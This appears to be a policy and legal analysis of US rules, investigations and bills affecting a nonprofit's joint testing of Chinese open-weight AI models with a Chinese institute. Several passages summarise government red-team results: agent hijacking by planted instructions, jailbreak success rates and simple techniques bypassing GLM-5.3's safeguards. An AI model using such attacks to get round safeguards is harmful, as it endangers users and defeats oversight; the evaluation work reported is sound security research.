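When a downloaded model runs on a machine with no internet connection, it cannot send users' questions anywhere. The remaining risks come from what the model writes. It might produce insecure code, repeat propaganda, or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document it reads. Evaluators run the model partly to find out whether it does these things.

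American cloud companies also host Chinese open-weight models on their own servers. The user's data then stays with the American company, but a ban based on who developed the model still applies.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | What it covers | Room for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency and state device bans | In force | Staff of that agency or state | Usually the DeepSeek app and website; some wording may reach weights | Varies |
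| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Proposed | Federal agencies | High Flyer's apps and services | Exception for security researchers |
| Defence act for 2026, section 1532 | In force | The Pentagon, and contractors on Pentagon work | Any DeepSeek or High Flyer model, including weights run offline | Case-by-case waiver |
| Defence act for 2026, section 6604 | In force | Intelligence agencies | DeepSeek on their systems | Depends on how agencies apply it |
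| No Adversarial AI Act | Proposed | Federal agencies | Any listed model, including weights run offline | Exception, with notice to Congress |

Section 1532 has no exception for isolated machines, although a waiver applicant could cite isolation as a way to reduce the risk. It is also unclear how far the ban extends to models that Americans have built from DeepSeek's weights. The statute covers a "successor" that DeepSeek develops, and an American company's retrained version is arguably not one. Freshfields expects disputes over the term.

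### How the government tests Chinese models

Six months after Commerce bureaus told their staff to avoid DeepSeek, CAISI, an office in the same department, published a test of three DeepSeek models. It did so under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directs it to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI must also assess how widely people use foreign AI, and look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems.

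The test compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and others that CAISI had built privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

CAISI found larger differences in security. It tested agent hijacking by planting malicious instructions in material a model was handling for a user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents built on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

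Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Chinese readers have an obvious reason to distrust a study presented this way, even if its measurements are sound, which is part of the scientific case for a joint test. CAISI's later reports are drier in tone and more generous to Chinese developers.

In December 2025 CAISI published a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading American models in hacking and programming. It scored 93.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5. In CAISI's tests, Kimi agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English, so an evaluator testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

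CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

### The tests of Zhipu's models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, gives the clearest account of how CAISI handles a Chinese model. According to the report, staff downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They did not use Zhipu's paid interface, so the test questions never went to the company.

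To check that they had set the model up correctly, the evaluators reproduced two scores that Zhipu had published. For the mathematics tests, they used a prompt that Zhipu recommends on the model's public page. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. An outside evaluator can therefore learn some of a developer's know-how from what the developer has published, without speaking to the developer.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. Overall it was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The gap depended heavily on the subject:

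| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
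| OTIS-AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 did much worse relative to the American models on CAISI's private programming test than on the public one. Training on leaked questions may explain part of this, though the private test may also be harder. Either way, public programming scores alone made Zhipu look closer to the American companies than it was.

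In CAISI's safety tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. DeepSeek had done much worse a year earlier. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without any stated bad purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, so a nonprofit that retrained GLM-5.3 to remove them and tested the result would add information that the GLM-5.2 report lacks.

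CAISI also disclosed that it ran the capability tests on versions of the American models without the outer safeguards that ordinary users face. Only a model's developer can provide such a version, and CAISI gets them from American developers but not from Zhipu.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September 2026 and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. A study by the American developer Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar view and found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the model's developer, so its criticism of the safeguards is worth checking independently, and a team with Chinese members would be well placed to do it. The chairmen of two congressional committees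 cited NIST's finding on Zhipu's model in a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee.

### Joint testing with Britain but not with China

CAISI does carry out joint tests. In July 2026 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute, and they published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had the model attack a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

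Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The two institutes ran only some of their hacking tests, which they said was because of how the model was hosted. They scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI had given it 21.4% in its own report earlier that month. The difference is small, but even government evaluators can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and finding out why is one of the more useful purposes of a joint test.

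Testing Chinese models is thus official American policy, but that policy does not extend to testing them with Chinese colleagues. CAISI's mandate treats Chinese models as things to measure and Chinese developers as competitors. It does not forbid joint work with a Chinese institution, but it also does not give officials the authority they need to spend time and money on it. The nonprofit can cite CAISI's reports to explain why it is testing GLM-5.3, but not why it is sharing the work with an institute in Beijing.

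### Conditions on federal research money

American universities take part in most research with China, and most of them depend on federal grants. Under a presidential memorandum of January 2021, known as NSPM-33, the main federal funders require senior researchers to disclose their outside positions and sources of support as a basic condition of funding. These include unpaid and honorary posts and in-kind support, such as a visiting student whose salary a foreign university pays.

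An American professor with a National Science Foundation grant could join the test of GLM-5.3, but would have to report it on the foundation's forms if the institute made the professor a visiting fellow or supplied staff for the professor's research. The foundation may ask questions, but disclosing the link does not make the project illegal. Concealing it can be a crime, and in 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to federal authorities about payments and a post connected with a Chinese university, not of doing research with the university.

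The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 separately requires universities with National Science Foundation funding to report annually on gifts and contracts worth $50,000 or more from China and three other countries. If the institute paid an American university for its testing time, a modest contract could reach that figure.

The same act does prohibit researchers on federal grants from belonging to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", and both they and their universities must certify that they do not. China has used such programmes to attract scientists with salaries, laboratories and titles. A programme meets the definition if its sponsor is in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or on a government list, and if the researcher receives a benefit in return for something improper, such as passing on intellectual property without permission or hiding the arrangement from an employer. An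 unpaid joint test with a published paper is far from meeting this definition, but a paid guest professorship could meet it if the contract forbids the researcher to tell the home university.

Congress also told agencies that their policies on talent programmes should not prohibit projects based on the "open and reciprocal exchange of scientific information", unless a listed institution or programme runs them. A joint test fits that description well if its questions are public, but less well if they are secret, which is also a difficulty under the fundamental research exclusion in the export rules.

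### Energy Department laboratories

The Energy Department is stricter with staff at its national laboratories, most of whom work for contractors. It bars them from talent programmes linked to the governments of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and restricts other positions and funding from those countries. Staff must also check their subject against the department's list of sensitive fields before working with a Chinese partner.

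Since April 2025, a provision of an earlier defence act has also generally barred Chinese citizens from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, unless officials grant a waiver. The exchange in which a researcher from the institute spends six months in an American office would be close to impossible there. An evaluator at one of these laboratories may still be able to download GLM-5.3 and test it alone, because the limits apply to people and partnerships, not to the model.

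### NASA's Wolf Amendment

The strictest funding condition applies to NASA. Every year since 2011, Congress has attached a clause known as the Wolf Amendment to the agency's budget. It stops NASA from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA passes the condition on to its grant holders and treats Chinese universities as part of China. The clause also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helps set national AI policy.

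NASA can proceed with a restricted activity if it consults the FBI and certifies to Congress in advance that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no officials with a direct part in human rights abuses. It did this in 2023 so that NASA-funded scientists could apply to study lunar soil from China's Chang'e-5 mission. Certification is slow and public enough that few people would attempt it for a small project.

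The amendment also shows that officials can apply a rule too broadly. In 2013 NASA's Ames centre in California turned away Chinese astronomers from a conference on distant planets, and several American scientists said they would boycott it. Wolf himself wrote to NASA that the law restricted dealings between the two governments and did not bar individual Chinese scientists from a multinational conference. NASA reversed the decision.

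No such clause applies to the nonprofit's private money. If the nonprofit had a NASA grant, it could not use the grant to pay for its share of the test with the institute. The amendment covers only bilateral cooperation, so it might not apply if a British laboratory joined the test, but the nonprofit would be unwise to rely on this without asking NASA. If Congress added the same words to NIST's budget, CAISI could still test GLM-5.3 on its own or with Britain, and would need a certification only to test it with the Chinese institute.

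## Congressional investigations and bills against joint research

No act of Congress prohibits a privately funded American nonprofit from testing a public AI model with an ordinary Chinese university. But congressional committees can demand the partners' emails, question the nonprofit's director in public, and press federal agencies to act against any university that takes part. Members have also introduced bills that would ban joint AI research or cut off federal money for it. The harshest bill, from Senator Josh Hawley, would outlaw almost every part of the running example, but it has not advanced since January 2025.

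### How the Select Committee works

The House set up the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023, with majorities of both parties in favour. The committee can investigate and make recommendations but cannot approve legislation, so bills introduced by its chairman, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, go to other committees.

A congressional committee often begins an investigation by writing to an organisation to request documents and answers by a set date. The committee usually publishes the letter, so the organisation's funders and the press learn of it at once. The organisation has no legal duty to reply, but a knowingly false answer can be a crime.

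If an organisation refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, as it did to three Chinese telecoms companies in April 2025. Anyone who defies a subpoena risks a contempt vote by the full House and then prosecution. A confidentiality agreement between the nonprofit and the institute would not reliably keep information from the committee, which could publish what it obtained. The nonprofit could not sue members of Congress over an unfair passage in an official report, because the Constitution protects what they say in their legislative work.

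At a hearing in June 2026, David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, named "academic collaboration" alongside hacking and human spies as a channel for Chinese theft of technology (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

The committee can also refer matters to agencies with powers it lacks. For example, the Commerce Department can put a Chinese partner on the Entity List, and the Pentagon can end a grant.

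### The DeepSeek report and Nvidia's records

In an April 2025 report, the committee found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, and that the model's answers followed Communist Party propaganda. The committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model. It also said that DeepSeek appeared to run on advanced Nvidia chips, some of which the US restricts.

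An evaluator with the model's weights can check the finding about propaganda, but not the finding about how data travels from DeepSeek's app. The claims about distillation and chips depend mostly on evidence from inside companies.

The committee recommended limiting exports of AI models to China and banning federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*. Eight months later, Congress banned DeepSeek from Pentagon systems and contract work. The committee's report was probably only one cause of that ban, since agencies had begun banning the app before the report came out.

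The committee also asked Nvidia for records. In January 2026 Moolenaar used them in a letter to the Commerce Secretary describing how Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. He acknowledged that nothing public had tied DeepSeek to China's military when Nvidia gave the help. An evaluator's notes from a video call on how to get the best performance out of GLM-5.3 could look much like those records to an investigator two years later, particularly if the institute had gained a military customer by then.

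### Reports and letters on universities

The committee has had more direct success with universities, three of which moved to leave joint institutes in China although no law required them to. In September 2024, it and the House education committee reported finding nearly 9,000 papers with both US defence or intelligence funding and Chinese co-authors. The committees singled out joint institutes in China, including Georgia Tech's with Tianjin University, which was on the Entity List, and Berkeley's with Tsinghua. Georgia Tech and Berkeley both said around the same time that they were withdrawing. The University of Michigan ended its joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University in January 2025, a little over two months after Moolenaar wrote asking it to.

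In March 2025, Moolenaar wrote to six universities, including Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, asking for details of their Chinese students' funding and research. Another report, in September, counted about 1,400 papers from Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners over two years. More than half involved organisations linked to China's defence industry.

These counts show that the collaboration was common, but not what the Chinese partners learned from it that they could not have read in the papers. They also show that investigators find cases by searching published papers for funders and co-authors. Publication is the evaluators' best protection under the export rules, but it also makes a joint test easy for congressional investigators to find.

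The Pentagon has since acted on similar concerns by ordering 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money, according to Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). The universities ended more than 80 collaborations, a result Moolenaar welcomed in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar: Pentagon Research Security Audits Protect U.S. Technological Dominance* (2026). A researcher at one of these universities who proposed a joint test of GLM-5.3 this winter would be asking permission from administrators who had just cut such ties.

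Under section 1286 of the 2019 defence law, the Pentagon also keeps a list of foreign institutions that it considers a research-security risk. In 2026 it added some of China's most prominent universities, as the state-run newspaper China Daily reported in *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026). The list creates no export licence requirement, but two of the bills below would attach new consequences to it.

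### The two reports of November 2026

The Select Committee published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* in mid-November 2026. According to ChinaTechNews's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026), the document describes four ways China gains access to advanced AI technology, and joint research is not among them. The four are buying chipmaking equipment, buying chips legally, smuggling chips, and using fraud to extract the abilities of American models.

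The Remote Access Security Act, one of the bills the committee endorsed, would let BIS regulate access to computers over the internet much as it regulates physical exports. If Congress passed the bill, BIS could require the nonprofit to get a licence before lending the institute time on a server in Boston for a joint test. Lending that time without a licence appears to be lawful today.

The joint report with the Homeland Security Committee, published on 20 November, is more important for evaluators because it covers open-weight models. The investigation began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. Both companies had built products on Chinese models, and the chairmen said these decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint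 Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). In July they extended the inquiry to the delivery company DoorDash.

Over seven months the two committees collected company documents, written answers and internal evaluation records. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics. The House Homeland Security Committee gives five findings:

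- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to trace.
- They choose the models for price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and quality.
- Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply training data.
- China deliberately spreads open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them, and its developers have begun to charge for what they once gave away.
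- The risks are growing with the models' abilities, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

The report's 12 recommendations fall under five headings: build an American alternative, find out which models organisations are running, share information about threats, punish illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with allies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says they include systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a ban on using those models in federal contract work. Without an exception for testing, such a ban could stop a nonprofit from evaluating GLM-5.3 under a federal contract, though the chairmen probably want such evaluations.

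The finding about ordinary evaluations gives the nonprofit a good argument for more testing, and for deeper tests than companies run before choosing a model. It is less useful for justifying a Chinese partner, because the chairmen propose working with allies and treat Chinese models as products of a hostile state.

Airbnb ran its customised version of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, and neither it nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The use was legal and appears to have sent nothing to China, but it still led to months of document requests and a critical public report. The nonprofit could expect at least as much suspicion, because it would be talking to a Chinese institution.

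The committees' use of internal evaluation records also creates a risk for evaluators. If an evaluator tests a Chinese model for an American client, the client may hand over the evaluator's report and candid comments on the model's weaknesses to a committee.

### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

When the investigation opened, the chairmen named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax as examples of Chinese developers. By November they had devoted an annex to Zhipu. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that, in the annex, the chairmen state that people associated with the 1st Bureau of China's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare.

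They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, this phrase usually means a claim is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks enough corroboration for a firmer judgement. The annex does not describe what the visitors discussed. The report also has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot weigh all the evidence. The claim is still much more specific than the Commerce Department's published reason for blacklisting Zhipu.

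The committees also cite purchasing records. In October 2024 the Chinese military sought to run Zhipu's GLM models on an office network. In July 2026 it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a practice network where staff rehearse attacks. These records are good evidence that the military wants the models, but weaker evidence that the developers help the military, because anyone can download public weights.

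The visits could affect the nonprofit's legal position if it dealt with Zhipu directly, because a bureau that does signals intelligence is very likely a military-intelligence user under the EAR. Moderate confidence that a channel exists probably falls short of the knowledge that triggers a licence requirement, but it is a clear warning sign that the nonprofit could not safely ignore.

The annex changes little in the running example, because Zhipu takes no part. The purchase of a cyber range is still a reason for the partners to be careful. Evaluators build similar practice networks to measure how far a model can get in an attack, so if the nonprofit sends a non-public one to Beijing, a congressional investigator might see it as training equipment.

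### Senator Hawley's bill

Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model shook American technology stocks. He wanted to cut China off "from American ingenuity" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*). His summary mentions research by American companies, but the bill also covers universities, research institutions and individuals.

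The bill defines an "entity of concern" as the Chinese government, its affiliates, and any university, research institute or company organised under Chinese law, whether or not it has military links or appears on a blacklist. It counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. Its definition of artificial intelligence covers most software, because it ends with a catch-all for any software that uses computation to "determine outcomes" or "collect data".

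From 180 days after enactment, the bill would ban anyone from importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, or exporting any to China. Wilful violations would carry the criminal penalties of the export control statute, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The bill would also add a chapter to the federal criminal code that forbids Americans to intentionally conduct AI research or development in China, for a Chinese entity or "in collaboration with" one. The chapter would also forbid them to transfer "information relating to research" on AI directly to or from such an entity. None of these bans has an exception for published work or safety testing.

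An organisation that violated the bill's ban on joint research could face a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Both would lose their federal licences, contracts and grants, and would be ineligible for federal financial assistance for five years. The government could also sue for triple damages and a further fine of the same size. The bill would add the offence to the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law, so a green-card holder convicted of it could face deportation.

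A joint test would almost certainly count as research, which the bill defines as systematic study "directed toward fuller scientific knowledge". Sending test questions and software to the institute, explaining methods on a call and exchanging results would all become illegal. Lending the institute a server or paying its costs would also be illegal, because the ban covers aiding research. The nonprofit could not host the visiting researcher, because he or she would still work for the institute.

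Even downloading GLM-5.3 would be risky under Hawley's bill, because the weights are AI technology developed in China and the import ban has no exception for public files. The nonprofit might argue that downloading a copy already stored on an American server is not importing, but few lawyers would want to rely on that argument in a criminal case. The bill could therefore prevent Americans from testing Chinese models on their own as well as with Chinese partners.

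Berkeley researchers Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, object that the bill would disrupt widely used software. Chinese engineers have contributed to PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building AI models, and to vLLM, a common program for running them. Under the bill, an American who put code online could be exporting it when someone in China downloaded it. Gupta and Reddie also doubt that the government has enough staff to enforce the bill, and think the bill would override the long-standing protection for fundamental research.

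They note that 19% of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while 10% of Chinese papers have an American one, and infer that Americans seek out the partnerships more often. This does not follow, because the same joint papers are a larger share of a smaller American total. The figures do indicate how much ordinary research the bill would make illegal.

Gupta and Reddie raise the harder question of how the ban applies to Chinese students at American universities. It covers work with Chinese nationals only if they work for or on behalf of a Chinese entity. The ban does not appear to cover a doctoral student with no such ties, but many students are still finishing papers with their old universities in China.

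The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. As of June 2026, the unofficial bill tracker wtfvote.us showed no further action.

### The SAFE Research Act

In August 2025, Moolenaar filed the SAFE Research Act as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), the draft of the 2026 defence bill. The act would have made researchers choose between federal grants and certain Chinese partners.

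The act would bar federal agencies from funding university researchers if they or their research collaborators had an affiliation with a "hostile foreign entity" in the five years before applying. Ties that ended within 90 days of enactment would not count. "Affiliation" covers any research or teaching relationship, including a visiting professorship. The act would also bar the Pentagon from funding any university that kept a research partnership with such an entity. Senior officials could waive either rule for national security reasons if they notified Congress.

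An organisation could count as hostile in three ways. It could be on one of 12 government lists, including the Entity List, the 1260H list and the section 1286 list. It could have taken part in a Chinese talent programme in the previous ten years, as many leading universities in China have. Or it could both be subject to a foreign adversary's "jurisdiction or influence", as every institution in China is, and support activities such as cyber operations or the "testing" of critical technologies. A Chinese institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities could arguably meet the third criterion because of that testing.

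The SAFE Research Act would not outlaw any of the seven exchanges, and it would not apply to the nonprofit, because it deals with awards to people at universities. But if an American professor joined the test and the institute counted as hostile, the professor would be ineligible for new federal research grants for up to five years after the relationship ended, even if private donors had paid for the whole project. A professor who already had a grant would have to end the relationship, and for five years after the grant could not share related unpublished results or expertise with the institute without written permission from a senior official. This restriction would cover unpublished test methods that need no export licence.

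The House passed the defence bill, including the act, on 10 September 2025. BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations* (2025) cited as an example of threatened work a cancer study of 8,575 tumours by National Cancer Institute scientists and Chinese universities. The example may not fit, since the text Moolenaar filed concerned awards to university researchers, not the government's own scientists.

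According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), university associations said that the SAFE Research Act's "enormously broad definitions" would in practice force every university to end its work with many foreign institutions. The AAU, which represents leading research universities, praised the armed services committees for their "balanced" approach to research security and asked them to remove the act from the defence bill. The Senate's version of the bill did not contain it, according to STM's *SAFE Research Act sparks debate over international collaboration*, and negotiators left it out of the final law.

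### The 2026 successor

In May 2026 Moolenaar tried again with the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (SIRA Act) (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and Senator Jim Banks introduced a companion bill. The new bill would forbid anyone working under a federal research award to use the money for research collaboration with an organisation on a government restricted list, or with "an individual associated with" such an organisation.

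This bill is narrower than the SAFE Research Act in two ways that matter to evaluators. It restricts what federal money pays for but does not make the researcher ineligible for grants, so a professor could test GLM-5.3 with a listed university using private money. It also replaces that Act's open-ended definition of a hostile entity with lists that anyone can check, although the President and three cabinet secretaries could add other restricted lists.

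In another respect the SIRA Act is broader, because it covers nonprofits and companies as well as universities. If the institute's university were on the section 1286 list, the nonprofit in the running example could not use a federal grant for any work with the institute. The bill names joint projects, co-authorship, exchange of data and results, access to software or research infrastructure, and visiting scholars. Merely downloading the model would still be allowed, because no listed organisation would be collaborating.

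An agency could waive the ban if the work was essential for a clearly defined scientific purpose that it "cannot reasonably" achieve without the partner. A joint test could plausibly qualify, since a finding reached by researchers from both countries requires a Chinese partner. The agency would have to notify Congress within 30 days and name the recipient, so the waiver could prompt a letter from the Select Committee.

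| Bill | Whom it would bind | Which Chinese partners | Effect on the seven exchanges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill | All American people and organisations | Any Chinese university, institute or company | Bans all six exchanges with the institute, and probably the download | In a Senate committee |
| SAFE Research Act | University researchers who seek federal grants; universities with Pentagon money | Listed organisations and a broad further class | Bans none, but working with the institute could cost a researcher grants | Passed by the House in 2025; not in the final law |
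| SIRA Act | Anyone working under a federal research award | Listed organisations and people associated with them | Bars federal money for the six exchanges with the institute | Introduced in May 2026 |

Moolenaar presents the SIRA Act as a way to turn the Trump administration's research-security measures into law. He argued in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research from China* (2026) that taxpayers' money must never benefit an adversary. In October he released the committee's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), a rebuttal of the bill's critics based on committee investigations, federal enforcement actions and inspectors' findings.

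Democrats on the committee do not dispute the aim. At a July 2026 hearing, Ro Khanna argued that China's army must not be able to "weaponize" American research, including "sensitive AI", according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*. The disagreement is over how broad the restrictions should be. At the June hearing on espionage, some lawmakers and witnesses said broad measures against students and researchers of Chinese descent would damage American security. John Yang, leader of the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". The SIRA Act is more narrowly targeted than the SAFE Research Act was, but its undefined phrase about associated individuals could still lead a cautious university to avoid anyone who had once worked at a listed institution.

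By June 2026 the House bill had six co-sponsors, all Republicans, according to AIP's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026*, and the Senate bill had none. The legislation's best chance of passing is probably through the annual defence bill, as it was for the SAFE Research Act.

### Smaller bills

The House has passed a bill that would widen the ban on malign talent programmes. The current definition covers programmes that "directly provide" benefits to researchers, and the bill would add indirect benefits, according to Senator Cornyn's office. The change would not affect an unpaid joint test, but it could matter if the institute rewarded an American professor through a third party, such as a foundation that paid for a guest post.

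The China Technology Transfer Control Act would require the President to control exports to China of technology and intellectual property important to the national interest, including AI. It could extend export controls to unpublished test materials that now need no licence. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as only introduced in August, and its sponsor, Mark Green, has left Congress. Like Hawley's bill and the SIRA Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

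## US–China talks on AI testing and what they authorise

While members of Congress were trying to stop joint research, the Trump administration was discussing AI safety with Beijing. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing models, but no official account shows that they have done so. The talks have changed no US regulations, so the nonprofit in the running example needs the same licences as before.

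### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The current talks are part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met for final preparatory talks the weekend before President Xi's state visit to Washington, according to The Star's *Scott Bessent confirms weekend meeting with He Lifeng* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism during those talks, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

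Both governments published the results of the visit on 26 September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's official list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes the same forum in almost the same words but calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China "in November 2026".

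In describing the dialogue, neither government mentioned testing or named an agency that would take part. Neither mentioned CAISI, the American testing body, or CnAISDA, its Chinese counterpart.

Public descriptions of the incident channel also lack detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), an Axios article, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the governments still had not said in mid-November who would staff the channel. The channel is for governments, so the nonprofit would have no right to use it if it and the institute found something alarming in GLM-5.3. The nonprofit could tell American officials, who might pass on a warning.

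### What Bessent said about testing

Bessent made the clearest official reference to testing in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Some coverage made this sound more definite. A summary in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) said that the dialogue "will share testing methods", but Bessent had stated only what the American side expected. EconoTimes pointed out that pre-release checks were on the agenda he described but not in China's public summary.

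Exchanging best practices also falls well short of a joint test. Officials could explain how many attempts they give a model at each task, or how they check that they have set the model up properly, without running anything together or sharing any secret questions. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information. A private evaluator can already share most such information with an ordinary Chinese university.

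Bessent may not have had an equal exchange in mind. In May he had told CNBC that the US would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI safeguards and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. Someone with this view would want to teach Chinese evaluators American methods, and might be less interested in checking American results with them.

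### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention testing. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that China's foreign ministry also recorded Trump calling for cooperation on super intelligence, but described no specific safety mechanism.

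BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a more substantial result. Xinhua's account does not use the phrase "minimum guardrails", and BigGo's article does not say what the guardrails are. AsiaOne reported a narrower description from Bessent, who said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. That commitment concerns the use of weapons and gives evaluators no basis for testing models with Chinese organisations.

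It is not publicly clear whether officials met separately for the exchange promised for November. The Korea Times understood the September promise to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange may have been a few minutes of a summit that also covered trade and Taiwan. There is no public sign that CAISI took part. Five days after the summit, the writer Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system, which suggests that the governments had not yet made progress on it.

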